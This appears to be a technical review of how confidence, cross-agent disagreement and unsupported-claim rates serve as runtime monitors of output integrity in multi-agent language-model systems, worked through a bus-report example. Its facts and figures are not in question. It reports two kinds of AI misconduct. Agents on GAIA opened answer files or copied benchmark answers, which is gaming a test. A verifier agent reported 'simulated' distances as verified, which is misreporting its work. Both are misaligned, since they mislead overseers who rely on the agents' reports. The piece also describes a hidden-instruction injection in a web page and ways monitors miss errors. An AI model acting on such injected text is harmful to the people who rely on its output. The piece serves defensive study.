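# Confidence, disagreement and unsupported claims as monitors of output integrity in multi-agent language-model systems

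## What the three signals measure and how an alarm is judged

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task or discuss it, and each reads text that others produced. Developers build such systems for jobs too large for one model's context window, such as long research reports. The agents communicate in ordinary prose, so when one makes a mistake, the next receives it with no sign that it is doubtful.

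The people who run a multi-agent system seldom know the right answer while it works, so they rely on runtime monitors. These are checks that run alongside the agents, without access to the right answer, and can flag, hold or reroute an output. They commonly use three signals: how confident a model is, whether agents or models disagree, and what share of the statements in an output lacks support in a source. Each signal is an indirect measure of correctness that depends on an assumption, and finding out how well it works takes some record-keeping.

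### A report by four agents

Suppose a city's transport office asks for a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. A planner agent splits the request into assignments. One researcher agent looks up prices, another looks up how electric buses have performed in cold cities, and a writer agent turns their notes into the report. The second researcher finds a table on a transit agency's page showing that range falls 32% on days below −5 °C. Its note to the writer is "range falls 32% in winter". The writer produces "Electric buses lose about a third of their range every winter." The researcher's note omitted the temperature condition, and a reader who sees only the report cannot tell that the source included one.

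Commercial systems are structured similarly. In *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic describes a lead agent that plans, subagents that search in parallel, and another agent that adds citations at the end. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) find similar roles in three open-source research systems and compare the flow of information through them to a game of telephone.

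Any of the four agents can introduce an error. The planner can give a vague or garbled assignment. For example, when Anthropic's lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A researcher can invent or misread a figure. The writer can drop a condition or add a claim that neither researcher made.

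*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from the first mistake to the final failure. The first mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run and passed through a median of five hops before the failure showed. Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made on adequate information, 26% with a fabrication, 11% with a misread or dropped observation, and 8% with faulty coordination, such as a garbled handoff. Fabrications surfaced after a median of five steps and misreadings after 8.5, though only ten runs began with a misreading. Anthropic's model Claude annotated the runs, and the study has no human annotations made under the same protocol for comparison. In 59% of the 88 runs that had an existing human label, Claude placed the origin within one step of that label.

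*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that later agents may leave an early false claim unchanged, soften it, correct it or amplify it. A check on the final text alone cannot show where the claim arose. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an error as having spread when another agent adopts it, whether by paraphrasing it or by relying on it without saying so. Searching later messages for the original wording would therefore miss some of the spread, as in the bus example, where "32% in winter" and "about a third every winter" share hardly any words.

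Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence that a monitor could have used. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on; one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. This is encouraging for anyone building monitors, but the sample includes only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain stray contradictions, so an alarm triggered by every contradiction might go off all the time.

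### Output integrity

Output integrity means that an output is correct, faithful to its sources and free of tampering. The term "integrity" comes from computer security. In *The Age of Integrity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explains that it narrowly means that nobody has tampered with the data, and more broadly that the data are correct from collection through every later use. Under the broad definition, an honest mistake is also a breach.

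A sentence can be correct, faithful to its source or free of tampering without being all three. Suppose a report says, "The buses lost 32% of their range on days below −5 °C." If the transit agency mistyped its own table and the real loss was 23%, the sentence is faithful and untampered but false. If the real loss was 32% but the page has no figure for cold days, and the researcher agent produced the number from its training, the sentence is correct but unsupported. If a seller of diesel engines broke into the page and changed 23 to 32, the sentence is faithful to a doctored source. A correct and faithful sentence can also result from tampering, for instance if the seller hid an instruction in the page that made the agent report this figure and leave out every favourable one.

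In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers measure hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) formally distinguish the first two cases: faithfulness is support from the supplied or retrieved documents, and factuality is consistency with the state of the world at a given time. On the third case, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that an AI system that interprets its inputs accurately "can be fully corrupt", because an adversary may have written the inputs. A monitor can therefore work perfectly for one part of integrity and detect no failures in the other two.

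### What each signal observes

Confidence is a property of the model that produced the answer. The operator can ask the model for the probability that it is right, which gives its stated confidence, or ask the same question repeatedly and take the share of samples that give the most common answer, which gives its self-consistency. The cold-weather researcher might attach "90%" to its figure, or return the same figure in nine runs out of ten. Treating either number as a sign of correctness assumes that a model is less sure where it is more often wrong. Confident errors violate this assumption, and a misread table could well produce one, since the model may misread it the same way every time. The number also depends on how the operator asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, questioned five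 small Qwen2.5 models in three formats and found that confidence barely correlated across formats. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. In about a quarter of those cases, the same model chose to pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two.

Disagreement is a relation between models or agents. Two of them can answer the same question separately, or a second model can read the first one's answer and accept or reject it. The monitor can also compute how improbable the first model's text is under the second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses this measure. Monitoring disagreement assumes that models rarely make the same errors. If two models each err on 10% of questions, independently, both err on only 1%, and even then they may give different wrong answers. If they tend to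 err on the same questions (error correlation), the share on which both err rises from 1% towards 10%. This leaves more cases where false agreement can occur, in which both accept the same false claim and no alarm goes off. Agreement between agents that have read each other's messages is weak evidence that a claim is correct. In the bus example, the writer agrees with the researcher because it copied the researcher's claim. The two researchers never disagree because they work on different questions, so a disagreement monitor would need somebody to assign the cold-weather question twice.

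The unsupported-claim share compares the output with documents. A program splits the text into checkable statements, looks for support for each in the designated sources, and divides the number of unsupported statements by the total. If the bus report contains 20 checkable statements and 3 lack support, the share is 15%. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) adds a second rate, which counts only the unsupported statements that later steps in the run refer to. If later steps refer to 2 of the 3, this rate is 10%. The paper defines these rates but does not test them. How well the share reflects correctness depends on whether the sources are right and the checker reads them properly. It also depends on how the program splits the text, because, as Belikova and Rykov point out, the splitting sets the denominator. If the program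 split the same report into 30 finer statements and the same 3 were unsupported, the share would fall to 10%.

### Counting true and false alarms

An operator turns each signal into an alarm by setting a threshold and holding, for example, every report with a confidence below 80%. To score the alarm, evaluators need outputs whose correctness they have established by other means. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. The two can differ widely, usually because of the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

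Take 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, 10% of the right ones. That makes 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%: slightly more than half the time, the person who investigates an alarm finds nothing amiss. The monitor lets 830 outputs through, and 20 of them are wrong, or 2.4%. The same monitor looks quite different on easier or harder work:

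| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Let through | Wrong among those let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 893 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 830 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 550 | 18% |

The monitor is the same in every row. Its precision on a hard benchmark, where models fail half the time, therefore reveals little about how many false alarms it would raise in a deployment where they fail 1% of the time.

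The base rate of errors depends on what counts as one output. If each sentence of a 40-sentence report has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the report has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. The scores of a monitor that judges sentences therefore cannot be compared with those of a monitor that judges whole reports, even on the same text.

### Coverage, risk and random abstention

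Holding back an output is a form of abstention, which makes every monitor look good because it can remove wrong answers but never add them. The number of wrong answers given therefore falls or stays the same whatever rule decides what to withhold, and it is zero if the system answers nothing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use two models to illustrate the problem. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers per question asked (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right answers (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They note that withholding answers at random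 lowers the rate of wrong answers "without improving a single decision".

The remedy is to report both coverage, the share of outputs let through, and risk, the error rate among those outputs. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient gives a curve of risk against coverage, and a fair comparison of two methods uses the same coverage for both. The baseline is random abstention, which withholds outputs at random. In the example with 100 wrong outputs, the monitor withheld 170. Withholding 170 at random would remove 17 wrong outputs on average, leaving 83 among the 830 let through, so the risk would still be 10%. The monitor lowers the risk to 2.4% at the same coverage, an improvement of 7.6 percentage points over random abstention.

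Zhang and colleagues also derive an exact link between risk and precision. Let r₀ be the error rate with no monitor, c the coverage and p the precision of the alarm. Out of N outputs, r₀N are wrong. The monitor withholds (1 − c)N of them, and a share p of those are wrong. Subtract the second quantity from the first, divide by the cN outputs that remain, and for a monitor that leaves the answers themselves unaltered

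risk = r₀/c − p(1 − c)/c.

With r₀ = 0.10, c = 0.83 and p = 0.47, the result is the earlier 2.4%; with p = 0.10, the precision of a random alarm, it is 10%. At a fixed coverage and starting error rate, precision alone determines the result. The full formula has a further term for methods that also change the answers. This term mattered when Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong. TruthRL had a lower average risk than confidence thresholds at matched coverage because it answered more questions correctly. Of the answers it withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, about the same as the 84.6% for a plain threshold on how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

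### Ranking outputs and stating probabilities

Precision, recall and coverage depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) both count a tie as one half. How ties are counted matters because models that state their confidence in round numbers produce many of them.

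The monitor from the table either raises a flag or does not, so it has only two scores. With 100 wrong and 900 right outputs, there are 90,000 pairs. In 80 × 810 = 64,800 of them, the wrong output is flagged and the right one is not. Another 23,400 pairs are ties, which count half and add 11,700. The total is 76,500 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is the same in every row of the table because it does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing signals across benchmarks. However, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 can still have a precision of only 7%.

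AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks wrong outputs as more suspect than right ones. Calibration is a separate property. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. The evaluator sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it.

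Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks and gets 700 right. All the outputs fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero. All 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong output tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Any confidence threshold passes either every output or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general rule that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields zero calibration error and identical scores for right and wrong answers.

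*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a model, which always outputs 70%, with one that assigns 95% to its correct answers and 30% to its wrong ones. On the same 1,000 tasks, the second model has a worse calibration error, 0.125, because its confidence is too low on correct answers and too high on wrong ones. However, its AUROC is 1, and a threshold anywhere between 30% and 95% removes every error. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The second model scores clearly better on it, at 0.03 against 0.21 (lower is better).

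For an alarm, good discrimination is harder to achieve than good calibration. An operator with some labelled outputs can fix poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, for instance by reading every "90%" as 55%. This rescaling keeps the outputs in the same order, so it cannot help a score that ranks them badly. Calibration still matters when someone acts on the number itself, for example by blocking anything above 85%.

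Judging signals by calibration error alone can favor the worse one. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), mostly because it stayed close to the overall success rate. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between confidence bins, and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

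Those models had at most seven billion parameters. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, by asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where agents browse the web and handle files to answer open-ended questions. On GAIA, some of the newest models separated their successes from their failures less well than older ones did.

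## Confidence: agents asked how sure they are, and estimates made for them

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent for one. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton sent the agent one more message at the end of every run, with the full history still in its context, asking for a number from 0 to 100. On GAIA, the message told the agent to consider whether it had found clear and reliable information, whether anything had failed, whether the question was ambiguous, whether the answer had the requested format, and whether it had checked several sources. On τ-bench, the message asked about errors, unfinished steps and the reliability of the tools. A program converted the reply to a probability. If it found no number, it used an estimate based on how many errors had occurred during the run.

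Rabanser and colleagues ran each task from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, five times. The 165 GAIA tasks have short factual answers, and a program checks the agent's answers against a key. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a run succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state.

They measured calibration by expected calibration error and discrimination by AUROC. Their printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, so an agent that answered "95" every time would score 0 instead of the usual 0.5. The paper calls the formula equivalent to the usual AUROC, but this is true only when there are no ties. If the group's software implements the formula as printed, its AUROC figures are too low for agents that often repeat the same round numbers.

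### Results for 15 models

Older models were badly overconfident. In an earlier round of the tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 42% of the tasks with a calibration error of 0.47, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its AUROC was 0.42, below the chance level of 0.5, so it tended to give its failures slightly higher confidence than its successes, unless tied confidence scores account for the shortfall.

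A comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released about four months apart, shows what has changed since then. The figures below come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
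| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The newer model is more accurate and better calibrated on both benchmarks. Its confidence distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones better than its predecessor's does on τ-bench, but slightly worse on GAIA.

The GAIA results for all 15 agents follow the same pattern. The five most accurate agents have an average calibration error of 0.16, against 0.44 for the five least accurate, but the two groups' average AUROCs are almost the same (0.70 and 0.71). The most accurate agent, which solved 79% of the tasks, has the lowest AUROC in the table (0.57), while the least accurate, which solved 13%, has 0.73. The more accurate agents are therefore better at stating their overall success rate but no better at picking out the tasks they got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn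 that this can give users a false sense of reliability, because an accurate average doesn't indicate whether the agent got any particular task wrong.

They suggest that τ-bench is easier to judge because the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer reacts to what it does, whereas an agent on the open web gets fewer hints that it has gone wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. When they withheld the least confident runs and plotted accuracy against coverage, most models did no better on τ-bench than random abstention. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 beat it, by a modest margin. On GAIA, most models beat it modestly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 beat it clearly. GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 on τ-bench looks a little more encouraging than those curves, but the benchmark has only 26 usable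 tasks, so a few failures can shift either measure.

The benchmark has only 26 tasks because the other 24 of its original 50 airline tasks contained errors. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, these included answer keys that listed the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. Removing these tasks noticeably improved measured calibration. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some of the overconfidence in older studies may come from errors in the benchmark.

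The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents tested on GAIA could open a file containing the right answers, and that in many cases they went straight to websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version of the paper. An agent that has looked up the answer can be both right and sure of it, but in ordinary use it would have no such answers to look up.

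Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because they considered it the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. Providers hide token probabilities and internal states, trained predictors need labelled runs, and a separate judge adds delay and cost. In 2026, three groups published methods that avoid some of these obstacles.

### Token probabilities from a surrogate model

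Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Confidence can be estimated from these probabilities, but an operator usually cannot see them. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) instead uses the probabilities of a surrogate, a small model with public weights, such as Qwen3-32B, that the operator runs alongside the agent. The surrogate reads the agent's conversation, tool descriptions and proposed tool call, and a program computes up to four scores from the surrogate's probabilities.

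Suppose the cold-weather researcher in the bus example queries a database of vehicle tests with two values, the country "Norway" and a maximum temperature of "−5". The first score, called teacher forcing, is the log-probability that the surrogate assigns to the tokens of these values. A low score means that the surrogate assigned these tokens a low probability, which may be a sign that the agent filled in the wrong value. But common values get high scores whatever the user asked for.

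The second score, request-PMI (pointwise mutual information), corrects for this by computing the log-probability again with the user's request removed and subtracting:

score = log P(value | context with the request) − log P(value | context without the request).

If "Norway" has a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it, its score is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. If "−5" has a probability of 0.3 with the request and 0.003 without it, its score is ln(0.3/0.003) = 4.6. Teacher forcing rates "Norway" as safer, but the request supports "−5" much more strongly.

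For the third score, the program asks the surrogate whether the call is correct and divides the probability of "YES" by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". For the fourth, it compares the probability of the function the agent chose with the probabilities of the other functions the agent could have called.

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge the same calls in two ways, once by stating a confidence from 0 to 100 and once by giving a verdict whose probability was used as the confidence. Using the probability instead of the stated number raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Since the model was the same, it evidently had information about the errors that its stated confidence did not convey.

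Which score works best depends on where the error is. The table gives the AUROC of the agent's stated confidence and of three of the surrogate's scores on four test sets. AppWorld contains interactive coding tasks, and NESTFUL contains calls that feed into one another. The two BFCL sets contain function calls, and in one of them the user has left out a value that the call requires.

| Test set | Agent's stated confidence | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-PMI |
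|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 0.79 | 0.89 | – | – |
| BFCL, short calls | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| NESTFUL | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| BFCL, missing value | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 | – |

The verdict works well for detecting that a whole piece of work is wrong, but its performance is close to chance when a required value is missing. An operator who does not know in advance which errors to expect can average the rankings from several scores. At worst, this average fell 0.019 short of the best available score, whereas the verdict or teacher forcing alone could fall short by 0.17 or more.

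However, averaging causes a problem on some tasks, where a higher teacher-forcing score means that the call is more likely to be wrong because the most natural-looking value is the wrong one. The program must reverse the score on these tasks. The surrogate itself needs no training, but to find out when to reverse the score, the operator needs examples from the same kind of task, with calls labelled right or wrong.

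The surrogate's advantage over stated confidence also varies widely. Across 2,439 items from five datasets, the verdict's AUROC was only 0.022 higher than that of the agent's own rating. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, it was 0.825 against 0.598, though Zhao and colleagues used a large surrogate for this test instead of a small one. On xLAM, a set of simpler function calls, request-PMI beat the stated confidence of three further agents by 0.07 to 0.28. On BFCL, the verdict only tied with the stated confidence of those same agents. Resampling was a poor alternative for the two closed models in the study because they repeated the identical call at least 94% of the time.

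Zhao and colleagues also tried returning the score to the agent along with the tool's result, so that the agent could reconsider. Success on a set of Linux command-line tasks rose from 40% to 52%, and on AppWorld from 60% to 73%. They repeated the experiment with random numbers in place of the scores. The real scores beat the random ones by 8 percentage points on the command-line tasks, but random numbers worked just as well on AppWorld, so the gain there did not come from information in the scores. They attribute the difference to error messages, which most failures in AppWorld produce but half of the wrong command-line steps do not.

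The method requires nothing from the agent's provider, but the operator has to host the surrogate. Teacher forcing and request-PMI also need software that returns probabilities for text the surrogate did not write. Reading a call is much faster than generating one. A 14-billion-parameter surrogate on a single GPU took a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds per call, and it can work while the tool is running. For teacher forcing, this model did as well as one about twice its size, but the larger model generally gave better verdicts.

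The surrogate can detect only errors visible in the call and its context. If the cold-weather researcher sends a sensible query and the database returns 23% when the true figure is 32%, all four scores can still be excellent.

### A probe on the agent's activations

As a model processes text, each layer updates a long vector of numbers for every token. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested whether these internal vectors predict success better than the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. Their Action Representation Probe works in four steps:

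1. Record the vector in the final layer at the end of each action, such as a shell command, leaving out the last "submit".
2. Average these vectors over the run.
3. Reduce the average to 64 numbers, which describe the directions in which runs differ most.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts success from these numbers, using runs whose outcome is known, and rescale its output so that it can serve as a probability.

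A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, ignores where the vector is and measures how far it moves. Between one point in the run and the next, for example from the end of the reasoning to the end of the action, it computes

d = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The method summarises such movements in 28 numbers and fits the same type of regression to them.

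Mammen and colleagues tested the Action Representation Probe and Latent Trajectory Dynamics on three small coding models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments: 200 tasks in a Linux shell, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems. They compared the two methods with a calibrated average of token probabilities and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, an earlier method that uses observable signals, such as token probabilities, from the whole run. The Action Representation Probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment, and Latent Trajectory Dynamics had the highest in the ninth. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the calibrated average.

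The paper's conclusion that the internal methods consistently outperform the others is nearly right for the probe, which did worse than Holistic Trajectory Calibration only once. But Latent Trajectory Dynamics did worse than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in four of the nine combinations, so what the vectors contain appears to be more useful than how much they move.

One of the baselines had good calibration but almost no discrimination. For DeepSeek-Coder on the Python problems, the average of token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002, which is almost perfect, and an AUROC of 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. The probe's calibration error was 20 times as large, at 0.04, but its AUROC was 0.78.

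The model computes the vectors anyway as it generates text, so reading them takes very little extra computation. But an outside operator can read them only in models with public weights, which rules out models that companies offer only through an interface. The operator also needs runs with known outcomes to fit the probe, and a probe fitted to one model's vectors cannot read another's, so a team of four different models would need four probes. The tests covered only coding tasks of at most ten turns, and the probe was fitted and tested on different runs from the same environment. It is therefore unclear how well such a probe would work on a long research task, where outcomes are also much harder to label as right or wrong.

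### Sub-claims scored from the record of a run

Most operators have no access to an agent's internal states, no labelled runs, and no money to run the agent several times. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these conditions that needs only the text of a single finished run. Another language model reads the text and builds an argument about whether the agent succeeded.

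The argument begins with the claim "the agent accomplished its task". The model splits this into narrower claims that are each necessary and together sufficient for it, and restates general claims in terms of the task. For the bus report, the claims might be that the prices match their sources, that the range figure is correct under the stated conditions, and that the report answers the transport office's question. The model then searches the run for evidence on each claim, notes the steps where the evidence appears, and labels it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The unverified label matters because agents often fail by stopping before they have checked that an action worked.

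In the third step, a model states a probability for each of the narrowest claims, in response to a separate request that contains the cited evidence and a shortened version of the run. Finally, a program multiplies these probabilities. If the three claims about the bus report receive 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, the result is 0.51. To find out why it is so low, a person can look up the claim about range and see that the source's figure applied only below −5 °C.

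The multiplication assumes that, given the record of the run, the claims are true or false independently of one another, which King and colleagues call a simplification. Multiplying also makes the result depend on how finely the model splits the task. Five claims at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if the model splits the same task into ten claims and again assigns 0.95 to each, the result is 0.60, although the run has not changed.

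King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or MiniMax-M3 worked on software bugs, office workflows or long tasks that called for particular skills. The agents succeeded on 73% of the software tasks, 39% of the workflows and 49% of the skill tasks. On all three benchmarks, the graph method had the lowest calibration error, the best Brier score and the highest score on a measure of how useful the confidence is for deciding whether to accept an output. The alternatives included asking the same model for a single overall probability, and having it judge success ten times and taking the share of favourable judgments. King and colleagues found that the gains came from scoring the claims separately and combining the scores, and that building the graph alone was not enough. In their summary of the results, they do not say that the method also had the best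 AUROC on all three benchmarks, and AUROC matters more for an alarm.

Another of their baselines used a surrogate's token probabilities for the agent's final action. It looked well calibrated but barely separated successful runs from failed ones. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who scored individual tool calls. The last action of a long run may be an ordinary "finish" command, whose probability gives little indication of whether the agent made a mistake forty steps earlier.

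The best version of the method cost between $0.04 and $0.07 per estimate, a fraction of the cost of the run. That is cheap for checking a report that took an agent an hour, but expensive if every tool call has to be checked. The method still relies on the model's stated confidence, although the questions are smaller and the model is given the relevant evidence. If the model overlooks a piece of evidence when it builds the graph, the later steps may not recover it.

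### Why one threshold does not suit every model

A multi-agent system may use a different model for each role, and some models may guess more readily than others when they do not know the answer. Suppose the two researchers in the bus team run on different models, and each encounters 100 questions it cannot answer. The first sends the writer wrong guesses on 60 of them and declines the rest, while the second sends only 5 wrong guesses.

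These rates alone do not show which model makes fewer errors overall, because a model that knows more faces fewer such questions. But if two models know equally much, getting an answer from the one that guesses more is much weaker evidence that it knows. If the writer accepts every answer a researcher gives, it applies a different standard to each model, and the text does not show this.

Stated confidence has the same problem. A stated 80% means different things from different models, and even from the same model on different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA, while every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench.

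A single confidence threshold for all models can fail even when each model's confidence perfectly separates its own right and wrong answers. Suppose model A states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, while model B states 70% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. A threshold of 80% passes all of A's wrong answers and blocks all of B's right ones. Separate thresholds of 90% for A and 55% for B would make no mistakes. If each model gives equally many right and wrong answers, pooling their scores lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.75, because B's right answers rank below A's wrong ones.

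The operator therefore needs to set a separate threshold for each model and type of task, using labelled outputs, and recheck it whenever a provider replaces the model. Scoring every agent with the same surrogate would put the numbers on one scale, but the operator would still need labels, because a high teacher-forcing score can mean opposite things on different kinds of task.

### From one step to a chain

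Even good confidence figures for individual steps do not give a figure for the whole report. Suppose the planner in the bus example is right 98% of the time, the price researcher 90%, the cold-weather researcher 92% and the writer 95%. If the report is right only when all four are, and if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that it is right is

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

No agent is wrong more than one time in ten, but the report is wrong almost one time in four.

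The independence assumption is rarely safe. Without it, the same four figures allow any result between 75% and 90%. The result is 90% when the other agents fail only on reports where the price researcher also fails, because the chain cannot be right more often than its weakest step. It is 75% when no two agents fail on the same report, so their failure rates add up to 2 + 10 + 8 + 5 = 25%. A vague assignment from the planner that misleads both researchers would move the result towards 90%. The calculation also assumes that no agent corrects an earlier mistake.

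The product is exact, even without independence, if it multiplies the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right *given that the first was*, and so on. The writer's 95% would then have to be its success rate when it receives correct notes. In practice, the writer states its confidence without knowing whether the notes are correct. If the cold-weather researcher has dropped the condition about −5 °C, the writer can reproduce the note faithfully and still report 95%. That figure reflects how well the writer used the notes and is only weak evidence about electric buses. An operator who looks only at the last agent's confidence will miss the error. Rabanser and colleagues note that one agent's hallucination can become an accepted premise for the agents that follow, and they list the spread of errors between agents as a subject for future research.

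Small calibration errors also compound across agents. If each of the four agents overstates its reliability by ten percentage points, the true figures are 88%, 80%, 82% and 85%. Multiplying them gives the report a 49% chance of being right, while the operator believes the chance is 77%.

Step-by-step scores are more useful for finding the weak point in a chain than for computing the reliability of the whole. Zhao and colleagues corrupted one tool call in each run, then repaired one call per run. When they chose the call by the surrogate's score, they repaired the corrupted one in 92% of runs on xLAM and 65% on NESTFUL, compared with 42% and 40% when they chose at random. This use needs neither independence nor calibration, since the corrupted call only has to score lower than the other calls in the same run. The test was easier than real work because every run contained exactly one planted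 error, while an operator does not know whether a run contains an error.

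## Repeated sampling: a model that agrees with itself

An operator can measure a model's self-consistency by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the answer can change from one run to the next. If it changes a lot, the model was probably guessing. The method works through any standard interface, but drawing K samples takes K times as much computation as drawing one.

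### Ten answers to one question

Suppose the operator of the bus system asks the cold-weather researcher ten times how much range the buses lose on days below −5 °C. Five answers are 32% in various wordings, one is "about a third", two are 23%, one is 40% and one is 10%. A program groups the answers that have the same meaning. If it puts "about a third" with the 32% answers, the groups contain six, two, one and one. Self-consistency, C, is the largest group's share of the K answers, here 6/10 = 0.6.

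C ignores how the other four answers are spread. Semantic entropy takes this into account. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented the measure in the journal *Nature*, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In its simplest version, with pᵢ as the share of answers in group i,

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

For the ten answers this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.09. The entropy would be 0 if all ten matched and ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten differed. If the four minority answers had all been 23%, C would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

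Both numbers depend on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers together if a language model judged that each implied the other in the context of the question. If the judge decided that "about a third" differs from 32%, C would fall to 0.5 and the entropy would rise to 1.36, although the answers are the same. In one of their examples, the judge separated answers giving an exact date from an answer giving only the year, which caused a false alarm. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) adds that if one model family both answers the questions and groups the answers, its biases could distort the grouping.

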